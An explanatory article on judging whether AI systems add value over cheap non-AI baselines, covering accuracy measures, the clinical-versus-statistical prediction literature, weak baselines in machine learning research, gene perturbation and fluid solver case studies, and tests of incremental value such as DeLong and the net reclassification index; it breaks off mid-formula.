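# Testing whether AI systems add value over cheap non-AI alternatives

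## What a cheap alternative is and why AI is compared with one

An AI system adds value when people do a task better with it than with the simpler methods they already have. Evaluators test this by running the system and a simpler method, called the baseline, on the same task and cases and measuring the difference. The system's accuracy alone does not show whether it adds value, because a form or a rule of thumb may handle the task equally well.

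In an invented example, a company sells clinics a tool that analyses a recording of a patient's voice and flags a lung disease. In a test on 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, the tool flags 80 of the sick and wrongly flags 90 of the healthy. The clinic already uses a form with three questions, about smoking, breathlessness and age, which flags the same numbers of sick and healthy people. The company can truthfully advertise its tool as accurate, but on these figures the clinic has no reason to buy it. That could change if the tool and the form flag different people. If the clinic used both and found 85 of the 100 sick people with no more false alarms, the five extra cases would be the tool's incremental value, which is what it adds to the result the clinic already gets from the baseline, in this case the form.

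Psychologists have held their own tests to this standard for decades. Hunsley and Meyer (2003), in *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment*, trace the idea to Lee Sechrest. He argued in 1963 that a test meant for practical use should not only beat chance but also improve on a brief case history, simple biographical data and a short interview, and ideally on cheaper tests as well.

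### Reading the accuracy figures

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test catches, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears, here 810 of 900, or 90 percent. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct. The voice tool raises 170 alarms, of which 80 are correct, or 47 percent.

Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. If P is the share of people who have it, then

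PPV = (P × sensitivity) / (P × sensitivity + (1 − P) × (1 − specificity)).

In a town where one person in 100 has the disease, the same tool raises about 107 alarms per 1,000 people, of which 8 are right. Its predictive value drops to 7 percent, although its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. Professionals confuse these figures. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* cites a 1955 observation by the psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen that their colleagues tended to treat a sign's sensitivity as if it were its predictive value.

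Many methods give a score instead of a yes or no. Evaluators often report the AUC for these methods, which is the chance that the method scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two sick patients score 7 and 4 and two healthy ones score 5 and 2. There are four ways to pair a sick patient with a healthy one, and the sick patient scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

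### The ladder of alternatives

The simplest baseline is a trivial predictor, which uses no information about the individual case. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) gives the examples of always predicting the most common class or the average value in the training data. In the lung test, calling everyone healthy would be right 900 times in 1,000, compared with 890 for the voice tool.

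In a famous early case, John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 experimental tornado forecasts in 1884, 96.6 percent of them correct. Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2 percent (Murphy 1996, *The Finley Affair*). But percent correct is a bad measure for a rare event, and Finley's forecasts were still useful. They caught 28 of 51 tornadoes, while the constant forecast would have caught none. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page by the Australian research centre CAWCR, puts their improvement over random chance at 36 percent.

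A trivial predictor also provides the zero point for measuring other methods' gains. Suppose it scores 0.80 on a task, a simple method scores 0.88 and a deep learning system scores 0.90. The simple method then achieves 0.08 of the deep learning system's 0.10 gain, or 80 percent. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* calls this fraction simple baseline strength.

The next alternative is a rule, often a single cut-off on a single number, followed by questionnaires and clinical scores. A clinical score adds up points for a few bedside measurements, and a nurse can work it out by hand. For example, a patient might get one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion, and the nurse would call the doctor at two points. A regression, which takes more work, uses past cases to fit a weight to each recorded variable so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible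 to the known outcomes. Comparing the AI system with a regression that uses the same data isolates what the system's extra complexity adds.

Current practice is a different kind of baseline. It is what doctors, loan officers or forecasters do now, including their habits and their use of any extra information they have. For a chatbot, which answers questions rather than sorting cases, the natural alternative is a web search by the same person in the same amount of time.

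The ladder ranks alternatives roughly by effort, which is a poor guide to how well they perform. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study in which 43 bank loan officers used financial ratios to judge which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They averaged 74 percent correct. Fitted linear models got about 78 percent, and the ratio of assets to liabilities alone got 80 percent. The last two results differ by about one firm, which is too little to show that the ratio beats regression, but the ratio clearly did about as well.

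### Where "non-AI" begins

A fitted regression learns from data, so it counts as machine learning by most textbook definitions. In a paper on clinical data in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, Hu and colleagues (2025) note that researchers often don't distinguish clearly between statistical and machine-learning versions of logistic regression, which is used for yes-or-no outcomes.

The law does not clearly separate AI from non-AI methods either. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which interpret the definition in the EU's AI Act, list learning from labelled examples as an AI technique. Yet they also list linear and logistic regression among established methods that do not go beyond "basic data processing". The Irish Council for Civil Liberties disagrees, arguing in *AI system definition guidelines fail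 to provide clarity* (2025) that logistic regression falls within the Act's definition. The guidelines are not binding, according to the Commission's notice, *Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*. They also note that predicting the historical average helps developers judge whether more advanced models "could add value".

The mathematics matters less to a buyer or regulator than whether anyone needs the AI product. A non-AI alternative therefore means one that is cheap, simple and available without that product, whatever technique it uses. Examples include a ten-variable regression on a hospital's own records and a web search in which the user ignores the AI-written answers that search engines now place above the results.

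### Meehl, Dawes and the case for simple sums

Researchers were comparing expert judgement with simple arithmetic before AI existed. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. He scored each parolee by counting how many of 21 facts, such as age, type of crime and previous offences, experts considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. They were slightly better than this count at predicting success on parole and much worse at predicting failure, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996). The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, while the count covered everyone.

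Meehl collected about 20 such comparisons in the 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Grove and Meehl later reported that the statistical method equalled or beat the clinician in every one. In their own review of 136 studies, 64 favoured the formula, 64 were about even and 8 favoured the clinician. They counted a study as favouring one side when the gap was roughly as large as 60 percent correct against 50. In most of the studies, the clinicians had more information than the formula used.

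Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, accepts the evidence but argues that Meehl's terms almost guaranteed the result. Meehl limited the comparison to questions with a few possible answers and machine-readable data, and scored both sides on their average success. Under those terms, the best possible method gives the same prediction to everyone with the same recorded data, based only on how often the outcome occurs among them. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on nine Fridays in ten but has just broken a leg. A clinician who notices the broken leg will be right about the professor but can still have a lower average score than the statistical method.

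Meehl's work offers two lessons for testing AI. First, fixed procedures predict well, and an AI model is a fixed procedure too. As Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, the advantage came from applying one procedure consistently, not from its simplicity. Second, human experts are often easy to out-predict. Much cruder formulas had out-predicted doctors by 1954, so a company whose model does the same still has to show that it beats such a formula.

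Dawes asked whether the weights in such formulas matter. He put every predictor on a common scale, reversed the sign of those that experts expect to go with lower outcomes, and added them all up with equal weight. The table gives correlations between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

| Task | Data | Human judges (average) | Equal weights | Regression, checked on new cases |
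|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 patients, 11 test scores | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades | 90 students, 10 variables | 0.33 and 0.37 (two groups of judges) | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 111 students, 3 variables | 0.19 (23 students only) | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges every time. They also beat regression in the two small samples but clearly lost to it in the large one. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per predictor to beat equal weights. The patient study (78 cases per predictor) and the graduate-grades study (nine) fit that rule. The faculty-ratings study fits it less well, because equal weights won even though the study had 37 cases per predictor, or about 18 in the half of the sample used to fit the weights.

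Part of the explanation is noise. Fitted weights soak up the accidents of the sample that produced them. Equal weights are somewhat wrong, but nobody estimates them from data, so they do not change from sample to sample; de Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues (2019), in *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature*, describe this as accepting bias in exchange for zero variance. They also reproduce a formula by Richard Darlington for the case of a single predictor. To minimise expected error, an analyst should multiply the fitted weight by

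s = 1 / (1 + ((1 − r²)/r²)/(n − 3)),

where r is the true correlation and n the number of cases. With r at 0.3 and 50 cases, s is 0.82, so the fitted weight deserves a cut of almost a fifth. With 1,000 cases s is 0.99 and the problem has nearly vanished.

Small changes to the best weights also make little difference to the result, which statisticians call the flat maximum. Dawes notes that X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80 even when X and Y are uncorrelated. When the predictors overlap, choosing better weights helps even less. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* shows that the equal-weight sum correlates with any other weighted average at least as strongly as the smallest row average in the predictors' correlation table. For five predictors that all correlate at 0.7 with one another, the correlation between the two is at least 0.76.

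A simple statistical model also relies on expertise to choose its predictors. Dawes cites a study in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated overall severity. The severity ratings did not predict survival at all, but a regression that combined the features the doctors had coded did.

Researchers disagree about when equal weights help. De Rooij and colleagues record that Howard Wainer claimed in 1976 that they help in almost any circumstance, and that Robert Pruzek and Brian Frederick replied in 1978 that they help only in very limited ones. Grove and Meehl found that unweighted sums did worse than weighted ones across their 136 studies. *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity* (2017) shows that adding a second predictor can make an equally weighted sum worse. When thousands of cases are available, a regression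 is a fairer comparison for an AI system than an equally weighted sum.

Simple models have another possible advantage when conditions change between training and use. Lin and colleagues analyze a case where two settings, such as two hospitals, share the same straight-line relationship between measurements and outcome but differ in the additional curves and interactions. A flexible model trained at the first hospital predicts better than a simple one at the second only if more than half the strength of those extra patterns carries over. Where the patterns are stable, the flexible model is the better choice.

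### Better predictions, better decisions, better outcomes

Claims for an AI system come in three strengths, and each needs its own comparison. To test a claim of better prediction, evaluators need only score the system and the baseline on the same past cases with known outcomes. Even this comparison can mislead if a confounder, a factor linked to both the input and the outcome, makes the system look informative when it is not.

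Claiming that a method improves decisions requires weighing the harm of each kind of mistake. Compared with never forecasting a tornado, Finley's method avoided 28 misses and added 72 false alarms. It was the better guide to action only if a missed tornado did more than about 2.6 times as much harm as a false alarm, and accuracy figures don't measure that ratio. The philosopher C. S. Peirce recognized this within months and published a formula for the average profit per forecast. Net benefit, a measure now common in medicine, serves a similar purpose. To improve decisions, a better prediction also has to change what people do, which it doesn't if doctors ignore a warning or would have ordered the same test anyway.

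Better outcomes are even harder to show. According to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, General William Hazen ended the tornado forecasts in 1887 because of a belief that a prediction would eventually do more harm than the tornado itself. Answering that objection would have required comparing what happened to people with and without the warnings, not just making the forecasts more accurate. Hunsley and Meyer report that Meehl similarly asked in 1959 whether the gain in prediction from psychological tests leads to more effective treatment than the person would otherwise have had. The cleanest way to find out whether an AI system improves outcomes is a trial that assigns some people to the system and others to the baseline.

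Past records are a poor substitute for such a trial, because predictions can alter the events they predict. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who expects certain guests to tip badly, serves them carelessly and gets a small tip. The prediction is accurate, but acting on it leaves both the guests and the waiter worse off.

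## Choosing a strong and fair baseline

Developers can make almost any AI system look valuable by comparing it with a bad enough alternative. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, call a baseline weak when the comparison underestimates how well that baseline can perform. This can happen without anyone meaning to mislead, because a research team may spend far more time on its own model than on the baseline.

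### How a baseline becomes too weak

Some papers include no baseline at all. *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?* (Király, Mateen and Sonabend, 2018) examined 121 papers that presented new prediction methods at the 2017 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Ninety-one percent reported no trivial predictor, so readers could not tell how much the new method improved on guessing. Only 55 percent included the best existing method, and 3 percent formally tested whether the difference between methods could be due to chance.

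Leaving out the simple method can make a small gain look large. *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* (Minhas, Asif and Ben-Hur, 2019) gives the example of a linear classifier that gets 95 percent of cases right and a deep network that gets 97 percent. A paper that mentions only the 97 percent is accurate, but its readers will credit the network with much more than the two percentage points it added.

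A baseline also performs worse when nobody tunes it. Most methods have settings that the developer must choose, and the best choice differs from task to task. Minhas and colleagues warn against tuning one's own model while leaving rival methods on their default settings. *Stronger Baseline Models* (Wolfrath et al., 2024), which re-tested several published clinical models, notes that researchers also often fit a regression that allows only straight-line relationships. Very low and very high body temperatures are both dangerous, for example, so a straight line misses the pattern. Adding a squared term captures it, which makes the baseline harder to beat while keeping it simple.

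A comparison can also mislead when the AI model and the baseline get different data. Suppose an AI model uses forty measurements per patient and a regression uses only age and sex. The AI model will probably do better, but that won't show that it makes better use of the data. Testing the two on different cases can mislead too. If a developer copies the baseline's accuracy from an older paper whose patients were harder to diagnose, the new system may look better only because its patients were easier to diagnose.

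### Rules for a fair comparison

Most of the following rules appear in the work of Minhas and colleagues, Király and colleagues or McGreivy and Hakim.

1. Test both methods on the same cases, and use none of those cases for training or tuning.
2. Give the baseline the same training data and the same information about each case, unless the extra information is part of the product. A tool that comes with a new kind of scan can fairly face a baseline without the scan.
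3. Put similar effort into tuning each method.
4. Use the best simple method that specialists know for the task.
5. If one method is faster and the other more accurate, compare them at equal accuracy or equal running time.
6. Report a trivial predictor as well, and state how uncertain the difference between the methods is.
7. Choose a measure of success that fits the intended use, and choose it before seeing the results.

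Wolfrath and colleagues also want practitioners to be able to see directly how the baseline reaches its result. A baseline can be fair without this transparency, though hospitals have good reasons to ask for it.

Sceptics can break these rules too, for instance by running the AI system with the wrong settings. The rules also apply to tests of AI agents, where the baseline may be a short script or taking no action.

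### Recommendations, forecasts and aftershocks

Between 2019 and 2023, researchers in several fields found that simple methods matched or beat neural networks that had looked like clear advances. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* cites a 2019 study of systems that recommend products or films. Simpler rules could often beat six of the seven neural systems that the researchers reproduced. The paper also cites a 2023 study of long-term forecasting, in which one-layer linear models beat a group of Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, on nine datasets. Later that year, PatchTST, a Transformer that reads a series in short segments instead of single points, generally beat the linear models.

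In 2018 Phoebe DeVries and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a neural network with 13,451 adjustable parameters could predict where aftershocks would occur with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.58 for a standard calculation of stress in the rock. A year later Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo reached the same 0.85 with a logistic regression that had two parameters. The stress calculation was a weak baseline, and the network's extra complexity added no measurable benefit on that task.

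### Solving the equations of fluids

Engineers simulate the flow of air and water with partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure and speed vary across space and time. Standard solvers divide space into a grid and calculate the solution step by step. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Developers train neural networks on the output of these solvers, hoping to get similar answers much faster.

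McGreivy and Hakim, of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, noticed two common mistakes in how researchers measured the speed-up. Many teams trained a network on a slow, highly accurate solver and then timed the network against that same solver, even though the network was less accurate. The solver itself could have run many times faster at lower accuracy on a coarser grid, so the comparison could exaggerate the network's advantage. Other teams timed their network against an inefficient solver when specialists already knew a far faster one for that equation.

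To find out how common these mistakes were, the two physicists searched for every paper that used machine learning on a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with a standard solver. They left out one popular type of network because researchers already knew it was slower. Of the 82 papers they found, 76 claimed to beat the standard solver. Of these, 60 (79 percent) made at least one of the two mistakes, 14 were fair, and 2 were doubtful. The fair papers tended to report smaller gains.

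McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger solvers. In nine cases the new solver was at least 100 times faster than the one in the original paper, and in seven it beat the neural network. The most cited of the ten papers had reported a speed-up of up to 1,000 times over a solver on a 64-by-64 grid. McGreivy and Hakim replaced that solver with a more efficient type on a 7-by-7 grid, and the neural method still beat it. A method that has only been compared with a weak baseline may therefore still be useful, but nobody yet knows how good it is. The ten were mostly well-known papers on one- and two-dimensional problems with regular shapes, so the seven-in-ten result may not carry over to harder engineering problems.

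Even a fair speed test favors the networks somewhat, because it leaves out the time spent generating the training data and training the model. Published results are also a poor guide to how often the networks win. Only 4 of the 82 papers reported that machine learning did worse, but it lost in seven of ten repeats. McGreivy and Hakim conclude that researchers leave many negative results unpublished.

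More recent networks have not closed the accuracy gap. *Do Neural PDE Solvers Learn the Right Dynamics?* (2026) lists errors for 16 neural configurations and for an ordinary simulation on a coarse 64-by-64 grid. After 20 steps, the best network's error was 0.030, about 6 times the coarse simulation's 0.0048. After 80 steps, it was 0.316, about 31 times the simulation's 0.0101. A network this inaccurate would have to be much faster than the coarse simulation to be worth using.

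### Predicting the effects of changing genes

Biologists can turn individual genes up or down in a cell and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. They cannot afford to test every gene and every combination, so they want a model to predict the results. Several groups have built foundation models for this purpose. These are large models trained on broad data, in this case the gene activity of millions of cells, and then adapted to specific tasks.

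*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five foundation models and two other deep learning models. The first dataset came from an experiment that increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The researchers trained the models on data from all the single genes and half of the pairs, then had them predict the effects of the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random splits and measured the error on the 1,000 most active genes.

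One baseline always predicted no change. The other added up the effects of the two single genes:

predicted activity = (activity after changing A) + (activity after changing B) − (activity in untouched cells).

If a gene's activity, on a logarithmic scale, is 5.0 in untouched cells, 6.0 after changing A and 5.5 after changing B, the baseline adds the two increases to 5.0 and predicts 6.5 for changing both. This baseline uses no data on pairs, yet all seven models had substantially larger errors.

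Addition cannot predict interactions, where the effect of two changes together differs from the sum of their separate effects, so a sophisticated model should do better there. The experiment contained 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of gene pair and measured gene. None of the models identified these interactions better than the no-change baseline did. For most measured genes, three of the models made the same prediction regardless of which genes the experimenters had changed.

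Some models are also claimed to predict the effect of changing a gene that was never changed in their training data. On three further datasets, none of these models consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average response across the training data. The most accurate method was a linear model that used data from a similar experiment on another type of cell.

Weak baselines help explain why the models' developers had reported better results. The linear model in the original evaluation of scGPT, one of the best-known foundation models, appears to have predicted no change for every unseen gene. To avoid the opposite mistake of putting the AI models at a disadvantage, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked each model's developers to review the code used to test it. One team sent a correction, but it made that team's model perform worse, so the researchers kept the original result. The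 study is limited to four datasets, all from cancer cell lines.

Other groups found much the same. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), a study from the drug company Pfizer, found that a simple method beat the leading deep learning models. *Systema* (2025) found that simple averages did about as well as three established models across ten datasets.

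### Did the measures hide real gains?

Some researchers reply that flawed measures of error make the models look worse than they are. *Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why predicting the average does so well.

Because most genes don't respond to any given change, a baseline that predicts no response can have a lower average error than a more useful model. Suppose an experiment measures 1,000 genes and only ten respond, by one unit each. Predicting that no gene responds gives an average squared error of 0.01. A model that predicts all ten responses exactly but is off by 0.15 on each of the other genes has an error of 0.022, more than twice as large, even though only the model found the responding genes the biologist was looking for.

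The other reason is that edited cells may differ from untouched cells in a shared way, whichever gene the experimenters changed. A common measure is the correlation between the predicted and actual differences from untouched cells, so a method that predicts only this shared difference can score well without any information about which gene was changed.

Mejia and colleagues propose giving each gene a weight wᵢ according to how strongly it sets one experiment apart from all the others:

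weighted error = Σ wᵢ (actualᵢ − predictedᵢ)².

They also estimate the best score anyone could expect, by using half of the cells from an experiment to predict the other half. On their measures, the average baseline scores at the bottom of the scale. When they retrained an existing model to minimise the weighted error, its predictions improved. In October 2025, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* extended the argument to 14 datasets and 13 measures. On the measures classed as well calibrated, deep learning models beat the average, the no-change prediction and linear baselines, but beat the additive baseline only in some cases.

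The critics are right that a good score for the average can be an artefact. But Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) point out in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions* that the critics' remedy, scoring only the genes that changed most, leaves out all the negative examples. In the invented experiment above, a model could predict large changes in the 990 unaffected genes and still get a perfect score. Mejia and colleagues reduce the problem by giving the other genes some weight, but a biologist who has to follow up every predicted change would still want to know about false alarms. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had also tried other measures, including errors on the most changed genes, and found the same overall result, although the critics reject the correlation they tried.

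Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for the models in *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*, which used ordinary error to test over 600 models. On the gene-pair dataset that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had used, they too found no clear benefit from foundation models. But on a larger collection, with about 2,000 gene changes in each of four cell lines, some models clearly beat the simple baselines. In one cell line, the best model closed 77 percent of the gap between the training average and the limit set by experimental noise.

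The prediction step in that result simply averaged the responses of the known genes most similar to the new one. More elaborate prediction methods brought no further improvement. The gain came from the description of each gene, and the ten best descriptions all drew on existing biological knowledge, such as which proteins interact. Descriptions from some of the models trained on gene activity, including scGPT, clearly beat a basic statistical summary but did less well than those ten. Cole and colleagues work at GenBio AI, which develops some of the models they tested, but their best results did not come from its models.

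In October, Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*. They compared eight methods on six datasets and found that the choice of measure can change which method ranks first. One common measure, precision, is the share of the genes predicted to change most that really do. When they raised the number of genes counted from 50 to as many as 4,000, a different method came first in 87 percent of the comparisons. Part of the cause was a flaw in the standard software, which copies a single prediction many times and then treats the copies as independent evidence. With 100 copies and 100 untouched cells, the test statistic is about 7.6 times too large. Once they allowed for this, the best method overall was a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that used a public catalogue of gene functions, which beat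 both the plain linear model and the more complex networks.

Averages over a whole test set may also hide gains on difficult cases. *Where Simple Baselines Fail*, presented at a 2026 conference, reports that simple baselines nearly solve about 40 percent of cases and fail on about 30 percent. Deep learning models did better on the cases where baselines failed, identifying which genes respond and in which direction, though not by how much. Data selection can also favour baselines. Sun, Zhu and Chen, in *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, found that always giving the most common answer for each gene was 62 to 80 percent accurate on curated test sets, but its accuracy fell sharply on the full data.

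The claim that nothing beats the average is therefore out of date, but there is still little evidence that large, complex networks are needed to beat it. A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, says "the jury is still out" on this question. It recommends choosing a measure that suits the intended application. For example, a laboratory that can follow up only 20 genes should check how many of a model's top 20 are right.

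### Letting an AI system build the baseline

Building a strong baseline takes time and knowledge of the field, and peer reviewers rarely have enough of either. Caleb Ellington, Elijah Cole and two colleagues tested whether a language model could build one. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, published in October 2026, they collected 36 prediction tasks from studies that had presented new deep learning methods in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals since January 2024. The tasks ranged from predicting the solubility of chemicals to predicting the strength of composite materials.

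For each task, the researchers rebuilt the original test with the same inputs, measure of success, and split between training and test cases. They gave the training data to Claude Opus 5, a model made by Anthropic, and asked for a reasonable baseline. The model had no internet access, graphics processor or pretrained networks. It could write one program and run it once, for at most 30 minutes on four ordinary processors. The answers to the test cases stayed outside its environment, and a separate program scored the predictions. The researchers ran five independent attempts at each task and took the median score.

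They measured the result by simple baseline strength, the share of the deep learning model's gain that the baseline recovers:

strength = (baseline score − trivial score) / (deep learning score − trivial score).

One task was to work out the force of a person's fingers from nerve signals in the muscles. The trivial predictor had an error of 5.59, the published network 1.95 and the automatic baseline about 1.91, which gives

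(1.91 − 5.59) / (1.95 − 5.59) = −3.68 / −3.64 = 1.01.

The baseline did very slightly better than the network. The formula works for errors as well as for scores because both differences change sign together.

Across the 36 tasks, the median strength was 95.5 percent. The mean was 85.7 percent because a few tasks went badly. On 12 tasks, the baseline matched or beat the published model. Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no usable predictions. Counting those as zero lowers the mean to 79.6 percent but leaves the median unchanged.

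A baseline with a strength of 95 percent can still have a much larger error than the model. On a task predicting the energies of carbon chains, the trivial predictor had an error of 11.2 and the deep learning model had an error of 0.254. A baseline with a strength of 95.5 percent would have an error of about 0.75, almost three times the model's. That difference might matter a great deal to a chemist, so readers need the original errors as well as the percentage.

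Many of the baselines were not simple in the usual sense. Of the 157 programs that produced a score, 47 used PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, and 85 used gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. The request did not require simplicity, and the main constraints were the limits on time and equipment. The study therefore shows that models built within these limits recover most of the published gains, but not that a regression or a rule of thumb would.

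The comparison was also not entirely blind, because Claude could read each task's documentation, which disclosed the score to beat in at least 23 of the 36 tasks. The score does not reveal the answers, and the researchers found no program that used it, but it may have given Claude a target to aim for. Claude may also have seen some of the papers or datasets during training. In a separate experiment on nine tasks, removing the paper's text made little difference, but removing the training data cut the median strength from 0.88 to 0.17. The baselines evidently depended on learning from the data they received, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain most of their success.

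The baseline recovered less than half of the gain on six tasks, all of which supplied raw sequences, such as DNA, or molecular structures instead of a table of measurements. Deep learning may have an advantage on such data because it can find useful patterns that a quick program would miss. But the baselines came close to the published model on several other tasks with the same kinds of input, and at least one attempt failed on each of the six.

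A low score can also result from missing information about the task. In the nine-task experiment, the strength on the finger-force task was only 0.15, compared with 1.01 in the main study, because Claude no longer had the task's documentation, which asks for a separate model for each person and direction of movement. A specialist should rule out missing information like this before crediting a deep learning model with the whole difference in scores.

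## Measuring how much an AI system adds

Once evaluators have a strong baseline, they can compare three models on the same unseen cases: the baseline alone, the AI system alone, and the two combined. A clinic can use the AI system's own score to decide whether to replace its current method. If the clinic can use both, the AI system's incremental value is the difference between the combined score and the baseline score.

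Medical researchers judge a new marker, such as a blood test, by comparing a model that contains the established measurements with one that also includes the marker, as in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* (Vickers, Cronin and Begg, 2011). This comparison doesn't test whether the marker alone beats the established measurements. An AI system's score can take the marker's place.

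A simple way to combine the two methods is to fit a regression with two inputs, the baseline's score and the AI system's score. The regression should be fitted on cases that the AI system did not see in training. Otherwise the system will look better than it is, and the regression will give its score too much weight.

An AI system that performs worse than the baseline can still improve results when the two are combined. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* (Chen, Samuelson and colleagues, 2013) simulated 15 measurements that together had an AUC of 0.841. Adding a sixteenth raised the AUC to 0.861, although by the paper's formula that measurement would have scored only 0.66 alone. It helped because its information did not overlap with that of the other 15. Under the same assumptions, an AI score with an AUC of 0.75 would add nothing if its correlation with the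 combined score of the 15 measurements were about 0.67 among the sick and among the healthy. Only a test of the combination can show whether an AI system adds anything, so researchers also tested COVID-19 cough recordings together with a list of symptoms.

### Is the difference in AUC real?

The most common measure of the gain is the difference in AUC between the baseline and the combination. It should come with a confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. The interval's width depends on the standard error, which is roughly how much an estimate varies from one sample of patients to the next.

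Suppose the baseline has an AUC of 0.80 and the combination 0.83, each with a standard error of 0.02. If evaluators tested them on different patients, the 95 percent interval for the difference would run from −0.025 to 0.085, and the gain could easily be chance. On the same patients, the two AUCs tend to rise and fall together, because a group that is easy to diagnose helps both models. With r as the correlation between the two AUCs,

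standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂).

If r is 0.8, the standard error of the difference falls from 0.028 to 0.013 and the interval narrows to between 0.005 and 0.055. The DeLong test estimates r and the standard error from the models' scores, then divides the difference by the standard error. Here the result is about 2.4, above the usual cut-off of 1.96, so the difference is statistically significant.

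The likelihood-ratio test works on nested models, where the larger model contains everything in the smaller one plus something new. Researchers fit one regression with the baseline alone and another that adds the AI score. They then calculate how probable each model makes the outcomes that actually occurred, which is its likelihood:

test statistic = 2 × (log-likelihood with the AI score − log-likelihood without it).

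Adding a useless score will push this statistic above 3.84 in only about 5 percent of large samples.

The two tests can disagree. Vickers and colleagues cite a study in which interleukin 6, a marker of inflammation, predicted heart disease even after the researchers adjusted for the standard risk factors. Adding it raised the AUC from 0.773 to 0.783, but the increase was not statistically significant. To find out why, Vickers and colleagues simulated studies of 500 patients and applied both tests to the same data they used to fit the models. When the new marker was useless, the DeLong test found a significant gain in fewer than 1 percent of studies, well below the intended 5 percent. It also missed real gains. In one setting with a useful marker, the likelihood-ratio test detected the gain 60 percent of the time and the DeLong test only 10 percent.

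Chen and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration replied that this was a misuse of the DeLong test, which is meant for finished models and new patients. When used as intended, the test had a false-positive rate close to 5 percent. The likelihood-ratio test was less reliable in small samples, giving false positives 10 percent of the time with 90 patients and 16 measurements. For a finished AI product, the DeLong test on new patients is the better choice, and it also estimates the size of the gain. The likelihood-ratio test is more useful earlier, when researchers have a single dataset and want to know whether a new input adds any information.

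Many studies have no separate test set and use cross-validation instead. They split the data into, say, ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has served as the test. The ten results are not independent, because the training sets overlap. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, examined 210 studies from leading journals that used cross-validation to compare models, and found that 97 percent used a test that assumes independence. They then simulated pairs of models with equal expected performance. The most common tests gave a false positive about 19 percent of the time, and 77 percent when the cross-validation was repeated 30 times. The DeLong test did no better on the dataset where they tried it.

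### Calibration

AUC depends only on how a model ranks people, so it does not measure calibration, which is how well predicted risks match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 of the people given a 20 percent risk turn out to be ill. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of dividing all of a model's predictions by ten. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but a man with a 40 percent risk of dangerous prostate cancer would hear his risk is 4 percent and would probably refuse a biopsy.

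Calibration matters most near the risk at which doctors change their decision. Confusing a risk of 1 percent with 2 percent, or 80 with 90, rarely affects what they do. *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong* (Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that researchers check calibration around those decision points as well as overall.

### The net reclassification index

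A useful new marker often moves the AUC very little, which led Pencina and colleagues to propose the net reclassification index. According to *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis*, it assumes that a valuable addition will raise the predicted risk of people who become ill and lower it for those who do not. In its version without risk categories, the index is

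The net reclassification improvement from using an AI system instead of a non-AI alternative is (share of the ill whose predicted risk rises − share whose risk falls) + (share of the healthy whose risk falls − share whose risk rises).

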